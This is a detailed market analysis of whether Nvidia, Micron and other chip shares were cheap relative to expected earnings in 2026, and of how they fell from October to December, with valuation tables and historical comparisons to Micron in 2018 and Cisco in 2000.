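Ehsan's view that investors still favored the leading supplier is a reasonable explanation for Friday. If customers have to cut spending, they may keep buying the Nvidia processors their engineers already know and buy fewer from AMD. But they might instead choose AMD to save money or avoid depending on one supplier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave diversification as a reason for the AMD agreement.

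This explanation fits the earlier part of the year poorly. If investors had strongly preferred Nvidia, its shares probably would not have lagged so far behind AMD and SOXX until October. Nvidia gained less when chip shares rose and lost less when they fell, as a less volatile share would, whether or not investors trusted the company more.

In November, Nvidia's board began investigating whether a relationship of Jensen Huang's had exposed business secrets, and Huang left as chief executive. The PHLX index rose 10.6% in four sessions because investors thought a weaker Nvidia could help its rivals, according to MarketWatch's *AMD and other chip stocks slide* (2026). AMD gained 18.9% over the five sessions to 13 November, despite losing 8.75% on the last day. Confidence in Nvidia's leadership therefore affected what investors would pay for AMD, but there was no comparable news about either company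 in October.

AMD's shares fell on 13 November, after analysts had begun to worry that Nvidia might invest less in other AI companies. Those investments had earned Nvidia the nickname "central bank of AI". Many of the companies also buy chips from Nvidia's competitors, so AMD could gain customers from a weaker Nvidia and still lose sales if Nvidia stopped financing the industry.

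## Were Nvidia and the memory makers cheap relative to expected earnings?

Several analysts thought shares in Nvidia and the memory makers were cheap. These companies were already earning enormous profits, whereas AMD's share price depended on profits the company hoped to earn years later. In mid-October 2026, Nvidia's shares cost about as much per dollar of expected earnings as those of the average large American company, although its profits were growing much faster. Micron's shares cost less than a third as much by the same measure. Investors who sold at those prices either doubted the forecasts or doubted that the earnings would last.

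### Who thought the shares were cheap?

The fullest arguments that the shares were cheap date from May to July, before the sell-off. Vivek Arya of Bank of America made the case for both Nvidia and Micron. *The AI Bubble That Isn't*, published by the share-trading app Webull, reported in May that Arya considered the rise in chip shares "earnings-led". He put Nvidia at 17.5 times expected 2027 earnings, about half its five-year average of 33.6. In July the bank called Nvidia's shares an "enhanced buying opportunity" because they had hardly risen that year while other chip shares had soared, according to investingLive's *Nvidia is too cheap versus chip peers, Bank of America argues* (2026).

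Bloomberg's figures from the same week, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, put Nvidia at 18 times the earnings expected over the next twelve months, its lowest ratio since early 2019. The S&P 500 was above 20 and the Nasdaq 100 at almost 23. By this measure, Nvidia was cheaper than about half the companies in the S&P 500, including the candy maker Hershey. Randy Hare, who directs equity research at Huntington Bank, thought Nvidia's steady growth justified a higher price.

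Eric Clark of Accuvest, an investment firm that owned Nvidia shares, said the price was low because many investors already held Nvidia and were selling it to buy other chip shares. If Clark was right, the price had fallen behind for reasons unrelated to Nvidia's profits and could catch up once that selling stopped.

Just after Micron reported its May-quarter results, Arya said on CNBC that investors still valued memory companies as they had before AI (Ehsan, 2026, *BofA Says Micron Is Trading Under 10x Earnings*). Bank of America thought Micron deserved 12 to 15 times earnings instead of its historical 8 to 10 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*). Mark Newman of Bernstein Research said the low price-to-earnings ratio was "effectively pricing an imminent collapse in profits", which Newman didn't expect (Axios, 2026, *Why the market's biggest winners look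 so cheap*).

Nearly all of these people work for firms that sell research, trade shares for clients or manage clients' money, so they benefit when investors want to own chip shares. Of the 82 analysts who covered Nvidia in July, 78 recommended buying it and only one recommended selling. Their average price target of $302 was 41% above the price on 16 October. Because so few analysts disagreed, their recommendations are little help in judging how strong the case was.

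### Forward ratios in October

Nvidia's forward price-to-earnings ratio depended on which period's earnings analysts used. Because the company was growing so fast, moving that period by six months can make an ordinary price look cheap. Barchart, a market-data website, gave ratios of both 18 and 23 in the same article. In July, analysts expected Nvidia to earn $228 billion, or about $9.50 per share, in the fiscal year to January 2027. At July's price of about $197, the shares cost 21 times that year's earnings but 18 times those of the next twelve months, which included more of 2027. A ratio based on calendar 2027 would be lower still.

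The next table gives the figures closest to the middle of October. Those marked "about" are calculated from share prices and published forecasts.

| | Date | Ratio | Earnings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 23 October | 18.7 | Next twelve months |
| Nvidia | 16 October | about 17 to 20 | Next twelve months |
| Micron | 16 October | about 5.2 | Fiscal year to August 2027 |
| SK Hynix | 13 July | 7 | Not stated |
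| AMD | 16 October | about 68 | Third-quarter forecast, annualized |

The S&P 500 figure comes from the data company FactSet, as reported in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). AMD's ratio leaves out the growth expected in 2027, but even at the company's long-term earnings target of $20 per share the ratio would be 26, so the argument that chip shares were cheap never really applied to AMD. Samsung is harder to compare with the others because much of its business is phones, screens and household electronics.

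Nvidia's range of 17.3 to 19.6 depends on how much analysts raised their forecasts after July. In July, a ratio of 18 at a price of $197 implied expected earnings of about $10.90 per share. On 16 October the shares closed near $214, or 19.6 times that forecast. Analysts had raised their profit estimate for the fiscal year by 13% in the three months before July. If they also raised the twelve-month forecast by 13% between July and October, the ratio was 17.3.

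The true figure was probably in the lower half of that range. By October, the twelve-month period had moved forward by a quarter, so it covered more of 2027. If analysts expected profits to grow 25% a year, that change alone would add almost 6% to expected earnings.

For Micron, the table uses the forecast of $168 per share that Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley made and Lichtenberg reported in June. That forecast was a few months old, but Micron's own forecasts had since been higher than analysts expected. Annualizing Micron's November-quarter forecast gives a similar ratio of 5.8.

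### How much could earnings disappoint?

A simple calculation shows how far a company's earnings could fall short before its shares cost as much as the market:

largest shortfall = 1 − (company's ratio / market's ratio)

In July, Nvidia traded at 18 times expected earnings and the S&P 500 at 20 times. If Nvidia earned 10% less than analysts expected, that discount would disappear, because a buyer would have paid 20 times its actual earnings.

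By October the calculation had become less favorable, partly because the market itself was cheaper. The S&P 500's ratio was 20.1 on 24 July, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), and 19.5 on 4 September, according to FactSet. Using October's 18.7 gives these results:

| | Company's ratio | Market's ratio | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia in July | 18 | 20 | 10% |
| Nvidia in October, forecast up 13% since July | 17.3 | 18.7 | 7% |
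| Nvidia in October, July's forecast | 19.6 | 18.7 | None |
| Micron in October | 5.2 | 18.7 | 72% |

So Nvidia was cheaper than the market in October only if analysts had raised their forecast by about 5% since July. They probably had, but the discount was small. Even a ratio above the market's would be reasonable if Nvidia's profits kept growing faster than average after next year, because each dollar of next year's earnings would then be worth more.

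At a share price of about $881, Micron would trade at 18.7 times earnings if it earned about $47 a share per year, about a third of its pace in the August quarter. If costs and sales volume stayed the same as in that quarter, memory prices would have to fall by only about 52% to cut earnings by about two-thirds.

Memory prices had roughly quadrupled in the year to May 2026, so a 52% drop would still leave them at least twice as high as in spring 2025.

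The market's ratio also depends partly on the same forecasts, which makes it an imperfect benchmark. Nvidia and Micron are both in the S&P 500, and Yardeni Research, which sells market analysis to investors, singled out the chip industry as a source of optimism about the index's earnings. If chip profits fell short of forecasts, the S&P 500 would also turn out to have been more expensive than it looked.

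### Low ratios at the top of a cycle

In a cyclical business, the price-earnings ratio is often lowest just before profits fall. Investors anticipate the fall, so they stop paying more for the shares while profits and forecasts are still rising. In February, Trefis, which sells investment research, gave this as a reason to distrust Nvidia's low ratio and pointed to Micron's history in *Nvidia Stock’s Cheap 25x Multiple The Loudest Warning Yet?* (2026).

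Micron's annual accounts show that a low price-to-earnings ratio can be badly misleading. The shares reached about $62 in late May 2018, during an earlier memory boom. The table shows that price divided by the earnings per share Micron later reported.

| Fiscal year | Earnings per share | Ratio at a price of $62 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $11.51 | 5.4 |
| 2019 | $5.51 | 11.3 |
| 2020 | $2.37 | 26.2 |
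| 2023 | Loss of $5.34 | – |

In May 2018, Micron's shares traded at 5.4 times that year's earnings, almost the same ratio as in October 2026. Two years later, annual earnings had fallen 79%. The share price had already halved by the end of 2018, long before Micron reported most of that fall. At about $32, the shares then looked even cheaper than in May, at less than three times the latest fiscal year's earnings.

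The same example also shows the limits of the objection. An investor who bought Micron at its 2018 high and held on had shares worth about 14 times the purchase price in October 2026. But Micron did not beat its 2018 profit until fiscal 2026, so people who had bought because of the low ratio spent most of those eight years waiting for another boom.

Newman's claim that investors expected an imminent collapse can be tested against the share price. Suppose Micron earns $168 per share in the first year and a constant amount, E, every year after that. Shareholders receive all of it and require a 9% return:

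$881 = ($168 + E / 0.09) / 1.09

This gives E of about $71, so the price was consistent with earnings falling 58% after one very good year and never growing again. Newman was right that investors were allowing for a steep fall. But $71 is about what Micron earned per share in the nine months to August 2026, and more than six times its 2018 record. The shares were cheap if the boom lasted for years, but their price still depended on memory remaining far more profitable than it had ever been before AI.

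### Could AI make memory less cyclical?

Newman and Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thought AI had changed the business. In earlier booms, the main buyers were makers of phones and other devices, whose customers wouldn't accept much higher prices. Data center operators can pay more. Luria told Axios that "the GPU can't do an AI transaction without memory."

This explains well how high prices rose, but it is a much weaker reason to expect them to stay high. If supply overtakes demand, prices will also fall more steeply because buyers barely respond to price.

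Memory makers planned to increase supply. Lichtenberg reported that Micron planned to raise its capital spending from $27 billion in fiscal 2026 to $45 billion in fiscal 2027 and expected the first output from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027. SK Hynix also planned to add some capacity in 2027, according to Webull.

Micron's long-term contracts provide better evidence of a change. They set both maximum and minimum prices, and Micron's management said the minimums would keep its gross margin above its highest in any earlier boom, which was in the low 60s percent. Brian Chin, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, likewise said the previous peak had become a minimum.

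That floor is far below current prices, however. At an 87% gross margin, chips that sell for $100 cost Micron $13 to make. At a 62% margin, the same chips would sell for about $34. If costs don't change, the floor is therefore about a third of August's prices, which agrees with the earlier estimate that the guaranteed prices are less than half of that level.

The contracts covered only about a fifth of Micron's DRAM, so the case for a higher price-to-earnings ratio still depends on the price of memory sold outside them. Even if they covered all of Micron's output, they could not justify the share price on their own. If every customer paid the floor price, Micron's operating profit would fall by about 82% and its annual earnings would fall to roughly $25 per share. The shares would then cost about 36 times earnings, nearly twice the market's ratio.

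Cash is firmer protection because Micron keeps it even if prices later fall. Bank of America expected Micron's cash to exceed its debts by $140 billion at the end of fiscal 2027, about 14% of the company's market value in mid-October. Micron had promised to pay out all its excess free cash flow after 9 December 2026, when restrictions attached to its US government subsidies expire. But free cash flow will be lower than earnings while Micron is building factories. Morgan Stanley forecast free cash flow of $140 billion for fiscal 2027, or about $123 per share, compared with earnings of $168 per share. At $881, the shares cost about seven times that forecast free cash flow.

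Arya, who wanted investors to value Micron more highly, also worried that expensive memory would hurt its customers. Arya called it a "tax" on data center spending, because each extra dollar spent on memory leaves less for processors and buildings. High memory prices could therefore weaken demand for Nvidia's chips before they weakened demand for Micron's. Phone and car makers might also buy less memory.

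*The Great Semiconductor Valuation Reset*, from the investment newsletter Street Alpha, argued in August that investors had valued cyclical profits as if they would keep growing. That fits the enthusiasm of the spring better than Micron's October price of five times earnings, which is too low for profits that investors expect to last.

### Were the earnings forecasts reliable?

Rising profit forecasts were the best argument against the view that the low ratios were a trap. Nvidia's ratio fell from 26 in September 2025 to 18 in July 2026 because expected profits grew faster than the share price. The same happened across the market. Yardeni Research calculated that the expected earnings of the S&P 500 rose 31% between the start of 2026 and 21 October, while the index rose 13.3%. Its ratio therefore fell 13.5%.

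After Micron's June results, analysts raised their earnings estimates by 26%, but within four weeks the shares had fallen about a third from their post-results high. Their forward price-earnings ratio fell to 6, according to *Micron at 6x earnings*, published by Livewire Markets, an Australian website for investors. Micron went on to earn more than analysts expected in the next quarter. But the analysts' forecasts covered only the next year or two, and the sellers may have been worried about earnings after that.

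Analysts also tend to change their forecasts after companies announce news, so a forecast can stay high for weeks after business has begun to weaken. S&P 500 companies that reported early in October beat earnings forecasts by 2.6% in total, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Earnings Beat Rate Tops Historical Averages, but Surprise Margins Lag* (2026). This suggests that forecasts had become less cautious. However, only 9% of the index's companies had reported by then, and neither Nvidia nor AMD was among them, so these results are weak evidence about chip profits.

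The bigger problem for Nvidia was that its forecast earnings depended on customers who were borrowing heavily. If lenders became more cautious and hyperscaler capital spending in 2027 came in 10% below Arya's forecast, it would still be 22% higher than in 2026. But if Nvidia's sales fell short by the same 10%, its profits would fall short by at least as much, because its research costs wouldn't shrink with sales. That would erase its 7% discount to the market. Investors could therefore doubt that Nvidia was cheap even if they only expected AI spending to grow more slowly than forecast.

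Sales to China were also in doubt. Chinese technology companies expected to spend about 46% of their AI chip budgets with domestic suppliers over the next year, up from about 30%, according to a Bloomberg survey that Barchart cited.

Nvidia's market share was a partial answer to worries about competition. The company had 97% of the market for server GPUs at the end of 2025, up from 95% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. But Alphabet and Amazon increasingly use their own AI chips, which that figure excludes because they are not GPUs. Nvidia could therefore keep its 97% share while losing some of its customers' spending.

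The comparison with 2019 makes Nvidia look cheaper than it was, because safe investments paid much more in October 2026. At 18 times earnings, a company earns 5.6% of its share price each year. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 2.7% in early 2019, but 5.09% on 16 October 2026. The two returns aren't equivalent, because Nvidia's earnings can grow while a bond's interest is fixed. But higher bond yields still gave investors good reason to pay less for the same expected earnings than they had in 2019.

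### The comparison with Cisco in 2000

People who thought AI shares were in a bubble often compared Nvidia with Cisco Systems. Cisco made the routers and switches that carried internet traffic, and in March 2000 it briefly became the world's most valuable company. Its shares then lost almost 90% of their value in two and a half years.

Cisco is a poor parallel because its price-earnings ratio was much higher. *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reported a ratio above 150 at Cisco's peak, compared with forward ratios of 11 to 26 for leading chip companies in June 2026. *Analyst Says NVIDIA (NVDA) Valuation Still 'Reasonable'* (Saleem, 2025) cited Tom Lee of Fundstrat, which sells research to investors, as putting Cisco's ratio at 60 in 1998 and 210 at the peak. The two peak figures probably use different measures of earnings, but both are far above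 Nvidia's highest ratio in 2026.

A ratio of 150 is dangerous even if the company does well. If it falls to 18.7, the S&P 500's ratio in October 2026, the share price drops 88% without any change in earnings, which is nearly as much as Cisco's shares actually lost. Nvidia's shares could fall that far only if its earnings collapsed or investors valued it far below the rest of the market relative to earnings.

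Cisco's customers are a closer match for Nvidia's. Many were young telecommunications companies that had borrowed to build networks, and Cisco had lent some of them the money to buy its equipment. When investors stopped funding them, their orders disappeared, and Cisco made a loss in fiscal 2001. Nvidia also had heavily indebted customers and had invested in some of them. But its largest buyers, the hyperscalers, had very profitable businesses outside AI, whereas most of Cisco's failed customers had no other profitable business to support them.

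Cisco is therefore most useful as an example of how quickly orders can disappear when customers lose their funding. Micron in 2018 is a much better precedent for the danger of a low price-to-earnings ratio.

### Which company had the stronger case?

The case that the shares were cheap was stronger for Nvidia, even though Micron's price was much lower relative to expected earnings. Investors usually pay more for steady earnings, and Webull noted that Nvidia's had grown almost 1,000% between 2012 and 2022, before the AI boom, with only occasional dips. Some of those dips were large, with net income falling 32% in fiscal 2020 and 55% in fiscal 2023. But both times Nvidia set a new record within two years of the old one, while Micron took eight years to beat its 2018 record.

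Nvidia's ratio reached a similar low in early 2019, which was an accurate warning that profits would fall over the following year. The shares still rose more than fiftyfold by October 2026, because a temporary fall in profits does little harm to a company that soon earns more than before.

Unlike Micron, Nvidia has no factories to keep busy, so it can order less from TSMC when demand falls. Its discount to the market was small and uncertain, though. The shares seemed reasonably priced for a company growing so quickly, but calling them cheap required more confidence in 2027 spending than the evidence supported.

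Micron's shares offered a larger gain if the optimists were right. At their historical price of 8 to 10 times earnings, earnings of $168 a share would make them worth $1,344 to $1,680, even without the change that Bank of America wanted. At the October price, those ratios imply earnings of only $88 to $110 a share, so investors were already assuming that Micron would earn a third to a half less than Morgan Stanley expected, or would earn the full amount only briefly.

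The clearest evidence against the argument that Nvidia was cheap would have been a cut in its expected twelve-month earnings to below about $11.40 per share. At October prices, that would have made it more expensive than the market relative to expected earnings. Lower hyperscaler spending plans for 2027 would have been an early sign of such a cut. For Micron, the price of memory mattered most. A fall of more than half from August's level would have removed its discount, and customers breaking their long-term contracts would have weakened the argument that its profits had become more dependable.

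A fall in the share price would not have shown whether the shares were cheap. Sam Ro, who writes an investment newsletter, distinguished valuations from prices on 18 October in the title of a review of the past five years, *You could be right about valuations but wrong about prices* (2026). *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?* (South, 2026) reports that by 22 November Nvidia's shares had fallen 41% in a month despite an excellent quarter. Nvidia's profits had not yet fallen short of expectations, but people who had bought because the price was low relative to expected earnings had still lost a lot of money.

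## What happened to chip shares after the losing streak?

The PHLX index rose 1.6% on Monday 19 October, ending a run of eight losses, but it soon fell much further. On 4 December it closed at 9,362.48, 15.9% below its level at the end of the run. SOXX lost 16.3% over those seven weeks, the same percentage as in the eight sessions before.

Daily moves also became much larger. During the losing streak, the index's largest one-day fall was 3.8%. Between 19 October and 4 December, it fell more than 6% on at least five days and rose 14% on another. In the next table, levels marked "about" are calculated from published changes.

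| Close on | PHLX index | Change that day | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | 11,316.34 | +1.6% | Rebound after eight losses |
| 22 October | 10,731.98 | −6.7% | Meta's results and doubts about returns on AI spending |
| 30 October | about 10,684 | – | Intel's shares plunge |
| 5 November | 9,011.14 | −12.25% | Fear of limits on data centers after the midterm elections |
| 20 November | about 8,409 | −10.7% | Report of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting |
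| 23 November | about 9,588 | +14.0% | Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang |
| 24 November | 8,832.50 | −7.9% | No clear cause |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | +3.9% | First close above 10,000 since 13 November |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | −6.4% | OpenAI's revenue stalls and Nvidia delays a filing |

### From Meta's results to the election

On 19 October, lenders became slightly less nervous about AI companies. The yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds slipped to 15.13%, EconoTimes reported. By 21 October the PHLX index was back at about 11,500.

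It lost all of that gain and more on Thursday 22 October, the first session after Meta's results. Meta had spent $34.91 billion on capital projects in the third quarter and raised the lower end of its 2026 forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). The upper end stayed at $145 billion. Meta also said its AI projects would take longer to pay off than its core business.

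For chipmakers, that forecast meant slightly more orders in 2026. Their shares probably fell because investors were thinking about later years, when a company might cut spending that hadn't paid off. Interest rates can't explain the loss, since the ten-year Treasury yield dropped from 5.13% to 4.96% that day. Most US shares rose, according to the Associated Press report *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026), published by ABC News.

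Intel led the next large fall, on Friday 30 October. Its shares were down 28% late in the morning, when the PHLX index was down more than 7%, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). Intel could not have caused all of the index's fall, because even if it made up 8% of the index, it would have taken off only a little over 2 percentage points. Qualcomm was down 11% and AMD nearly 10%, while Nvidia was down less than 4%.

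The index lost 15.4% in October, which puts its close that day at about 10,684. If it was still down 7% at the close, it had ended the previous day close to 11,500. In that case, chip shares had recovered almost all of their fall after Meta's results, then lost the same amount again.

Thursday 5 November was the index's worst day since March 2020. AMD lost 17.3%, Micron 17.5% and Nvidia 9.3%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). The Democrats had done well in the midterm elections two days earlier. Agence France-Presse reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026) that investors were worried newly elected officials would restrict data center construction.

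That worry is reasonable, because a data center that can't be built for lack of permission doesn't need chips, however easily its owner can borrow. But the timing is odd, because technology shares rose after the election and crashed a day later, so the same result would have to explain both moves. No new restrictions had taken effect. The election may have given investors a reason to sell shares they already doubted.

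Micron's fall that day illustrates how little protection a low price-earnings ratio gives. *Micron Just Closed Below $800 for the First Time Since July* (Ehsan, 2026) put the shares at about five times forward earnings on 4 November, and they lost more than a sixth of their value in the next session.

### How much of Nvidia's loss was its own?

From early November, Nvidia's shares fell for reasons largely unrelated to the rest of the industry. After Huang resigned on 11 November, Nvidia closed down 4.34%, while Broadcom and AMD each rose more than 5%, according to headlines listed with 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Micron’s Five-Session Gain Reaches 16% as Nvidia Loses 11%* (2026) reported on 13 November that Micron had gained 16% over five sessions and Nvidia had lost 11%.

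On Friday 20 November, Reuters reported that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, were examining Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia closed at $125.53, down 48% from its 6 October record, according to *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (Phillips, 2026).

Comparing the company with the PHLX index helps separate its troubles from the industry's. Nvidia's price of about $182 on 5 November is calculated from its 2.6% loss for the year to that date.

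| | PHLX index | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October to 5 November | −19% | −15% |
| 5 to 20 November | −7% | −31% |
| Whole period | −24% | −41% |

Roughly half of Nvidia's fall over the whole period probably came from doubts about the company. If its shares had fallen by the same percentage as the index, they would have dropped from about $214 to $162. They fell to $125.53, so about 40% of the loss was specific to Nvidia. But Nvidia usually fell less than other chip shares, and lost only about two thirds as much as the index during the October streak. At that ratio, it would have fallen only to about $179, which makes about 60% of the loss specific to Nvidia.

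Nvidia's fall had little effect on SOXX. The fund lost about 25% between 16 October and 20 November. Nvidia made up around 7.5% of the fund, so its fall accounted for only about three percentage points of that loss.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the PHLX index jumped 14%. It lost 64% of that gain the next day. Ehsan (2026) counted only two other times since 1994 when the index gained at least 10% and then lost at least 7% in the following session (*Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*). These were in March 2020, during the pandemic crash, and April 2025, when President Trump paused most new tariffs.

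News reports said Huang's departure had lifted Nvidia's rivals earlier in the month. If so, they should have fallen when Huang returned, but SOXX rose 13.6%, and even a 30% gain in Nvidia would have added only about two points to that. A simpler explanation is that many investors wanted to buy after Friday's loss of almost 11%, and the news gave them a reason.

### Was demand for chips weakening?

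The sales figures published in these weeks were strong. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry trade group, put September's worldwide chip sales at $172.58 billion, up 146.8% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier.

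The September figure is a three-month average, so it covers the whole third quarter, when sales were $517.7 billion. The next table adds the first-quarter figure from Thoelcke (2026), *SOXX Is Splitting 3-for-1 Again*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Worldwide chip sales | Increase on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $298.5 billion | – |
| Second | about $417 billion | about $119 billion (40%) |
| Third | $517.7 billion | about $101 billion (24%) |

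Sales were still growing very fast, but the increase was smaller in the third quarter than in the second, in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Much of the growth came from higher prices. In the first quarter, sales rose 79% from a year earlier and the average selling price rose 57%, which means the industry sold only about 14% more chips.

Like TSMC's October results, these figures are weak evidence about orders for 2027. Thoelcke thought the warning sign would be a large cloud company cutting its spending forecast or leaving it unchanged. Meta had raised the midpoint of its forecast, but by less than 2%. Kristina Hooper of the investment firm Man Group was already considering that companies might build fewer data centers in 2027 than investors expected, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week* (2026).

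At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That puts the target at a little over $60 billion. Until then, investors had mostly worried about how AI companies would pay for data centers. The revenue shortfall was a sign that one of the largest might not have enough paying customers to fill them.

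The losses on Friday 4 December fit this explanation well, because shares in companies that depended on OpenAI or on borrowed money fell the most. CoreWeave lost 12.2% and Oracle, which has a $300 billion data center contract with OpenAI, lost 9.5%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. AMD, which also has a very large order from OpenAI, fell 8.0%. Micron lost only 4.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

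Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, rose 4.1% to a record. Anthropic's revenue was still growing well, so Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thought customers were probably moving between AI companies. If so, total demand for computing could keep rising. But chipmakers could lose sales if OpenAI couldn't pay for what it had ordered and Anthropic bought computing power from other suppliers.

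Nvidia had an additional problem that day and fell 7.8%. It missed the deadline for its quarterly report to the SEC and disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). A material weakness means a company's checks might miss a serious error in its accounts, not that anyone has found one. Nvidia said senior managers had not set the right example and had failed to report relationships as its rules required. It expected to file the report by 9 December.

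### What had a buyer gained or lost by 4 December?

Someone who bought SOXX, Micron, AMD or Nvidia at the close on 16 October, after eight days of falling prices, had lost money. SOXX's October price in the table is adjusted for its 5 November share split.

| | 16 October | 4 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOXX | $164.46 | $137.60 | −16.3% |
| Micron | about $881 | about $708 | about −20% |
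| AMD | about $528 | about $451 | about −15% |
| Nvidia | about $214 | about $150 | about −30% |
| S&P 500 | 7,659.44 | 7,297.07 | −4.7% |

AMD's December price is fairly reliable. EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026) implies that AMD closed at $490.43 the day before, and the shares then lost 8.0%.

Micron's share price is less certain because *Micron Is Down 11% in a Month* (South, 2026) gives the loss but not the starting date. If the month began on 4 November, when the shares closed at $795.23 (EconoTimes, *Micron Shares Drop 17.5% as Chip and Storage Stocks Retreat*, 2026), an 11% loss would put the price at $708. If it began after the crash of 5 November, the price would be only about $584 and the buyer's loss would be 34%. The later start is less likely because SOXX rose about 4% between 5 November and 4 December.

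The Nvidia figure is a rough estimate based on VanEck's semiconductor fund. Nvidia made up just over 19% of the fund at the end of September and 17.2% in early December, so its price had fallen about 10% relative to the fund. If the fund fell about as much as the PHLX index, and Nvidia rose in line with that index in the first days of October, the shares were worth about $150 on 4 December. The true loss could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. The loss was certainly larger on 20 November, when the buyer was down 41%.

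*Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) lists AMD as SOXX's largest holding in early December, at 9.5%. AMD's price had fallen about as much as the fund's since September, so the September reset can't have cut its weight to 4%. Withdrawals from SOXX in October therefore put more pressure on AMD's shares than on Nvidia's, relative to normal trading, but probably still too little to explain AMD's larger fall.

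A low price relative to expected earnings did not protect buyers of Micron and Nvidia after 16 October. AMD was by far the most expensive of the three by that measure, yet it lost the least. Part of the reason is that AMD had already fallen further than Nvidia during the streak. From 6 October, AMD lost about 31% and SOXX 30%, so AMD did no better than the average chip share. Nvidia also had the problems with its management and accounts. But neither point explains why Micron, which had no such scandal, lost about four times as much as the S&P 500.

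### Did lower forecasts or a lower multiple cause Nvidia's fall?

A fall in a share's price must come from lower earnings per share, a lower price-earnings ratio (or multiple), or both. Phillips's figures, which use adjusted earnings over the last four reported quarters, are enough to separate the two for Nvidia.

| | 6 October | 20 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $239.24 | $125.53 | −48% |
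| Earnings per share | about $7.04 | $8.39 | +19% |
| Price-earnings ratio | 34 | 15 | −56% |

Nvidia reported another very good quarter, so its earnings rose while its shares fell. The lower multiple therefore accounts for more than the whole loss. If the multiple had stayed at 34, the shares would have been worth about $285. A multiple of 15 was Nvidia's lowest since at least 2014, compared with a median of 45.

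Earnings forecasts support the same conclusion. Phillips put Nvidia at 8.2 times forward earnings on 20 November, which implies that analysts expected about $15.30 per share, up from roughly $11 to $12 in mid-October. Some of that increase may come from a forecast period that ends later, but there is no sign that analysts had cut their forecasts. Expected earnings were also well above $11.40, the level below which Nvidia would have been more expensive than the market in October.

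However, if investors expect lower earnings than analysts forecast, the multiple based on those forecasts can fall even when investors are selling because they expect lower profits. Suppose investors were still willing to pay 17.3 times the earnings they themselves expected, as they may have been in October. At a share price of $125.53, they would have expected earnings of about $7.26 per share, less than Nvidia had earned in the past year. So either they expected profits to fall, or they had become much less willing to pay for uncertain profits.

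Phillips thought the price implied that Nvidia's growth was nearly over. To earn 10% a year for five years, a buyer at $125.53 would need the shares to reach about $202. At 20 times earnings, that would take earnings of about $10.11 per share, 20% more than Nvidia had already earned. Phillips said total profit would need to grow only 7.9%, presumably because Nvidia would buy back some of its shares.

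That is a low target for a company whose revenue had just doubled, but it depends heavily on the assumed ratio of 20. If the ratio stayed at 15, earnings per share would have to grow 61% over the five years. A buyer who relies on the ratio recovering is partly betting that other investors will value the same earnings more highly.

### Had the argument failed?

By December, the argument had clearly failed as advice about when to buy. Anyone who bought in October because the shares looked cheap could have bought all of them for less a few weeks later. Nvidia's discount to the market in October gave less protection than it had seemed to, because investors halved its multiple even though its profits had not fallen.

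Tully (2026) made a stronger case in Fortune that Nvidia's lower price was justified. When he wrote *Jensen Huang’s downfall cut Nvidia’s P/E by a third* on 12 November, the shares had fallen from $243 to $161 and their trailing price-to-earnings ratio from 30 to 20. (Phillips's ratio of 34 for early October probably uses a different measure of earnings.) Tully accepted that Nvidia looked like a bargain by the usual measures. Its sales had risen 26% in a single quarter, and its gross margin was 75%.

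But Tully thought those profits depended on Nvidia staying well ahead of its competitors. An executive at one of Nvidia's customers put its lead at 18 to 24 months and credited much of it to Huang. If Nvidia lost that lead, it would have to lower its prices to compete with cheaper chips from AMD, Google and Amazon. Intel once had a similar lead and, in the executive's view, never recovered after losing it.

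Tully was also concerned about how Nvidia used its cash. The company had generated $105 billion in free cash flow over four quarters but used only $32 billion of it to buy back shares. It had also invested in customers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave and guaranteed billions of dollars of borrowing for data centers that would use its chips, which added to the worry about circular deals.

Tully's cash flow figure makes Nvidia look much less cheap. On 20 November the company was worth about $3 trillion, or 29 times its free cash flow. The ratio of 15 was based on adjusted earnings, which were almost twice as high as free cash flow. A fast-growing company often has a lot of cash tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills, so some of the difference may be temporary. Still, investors who doubted Nvidia's accounts had good reason to give more weight to cash than to earnings.

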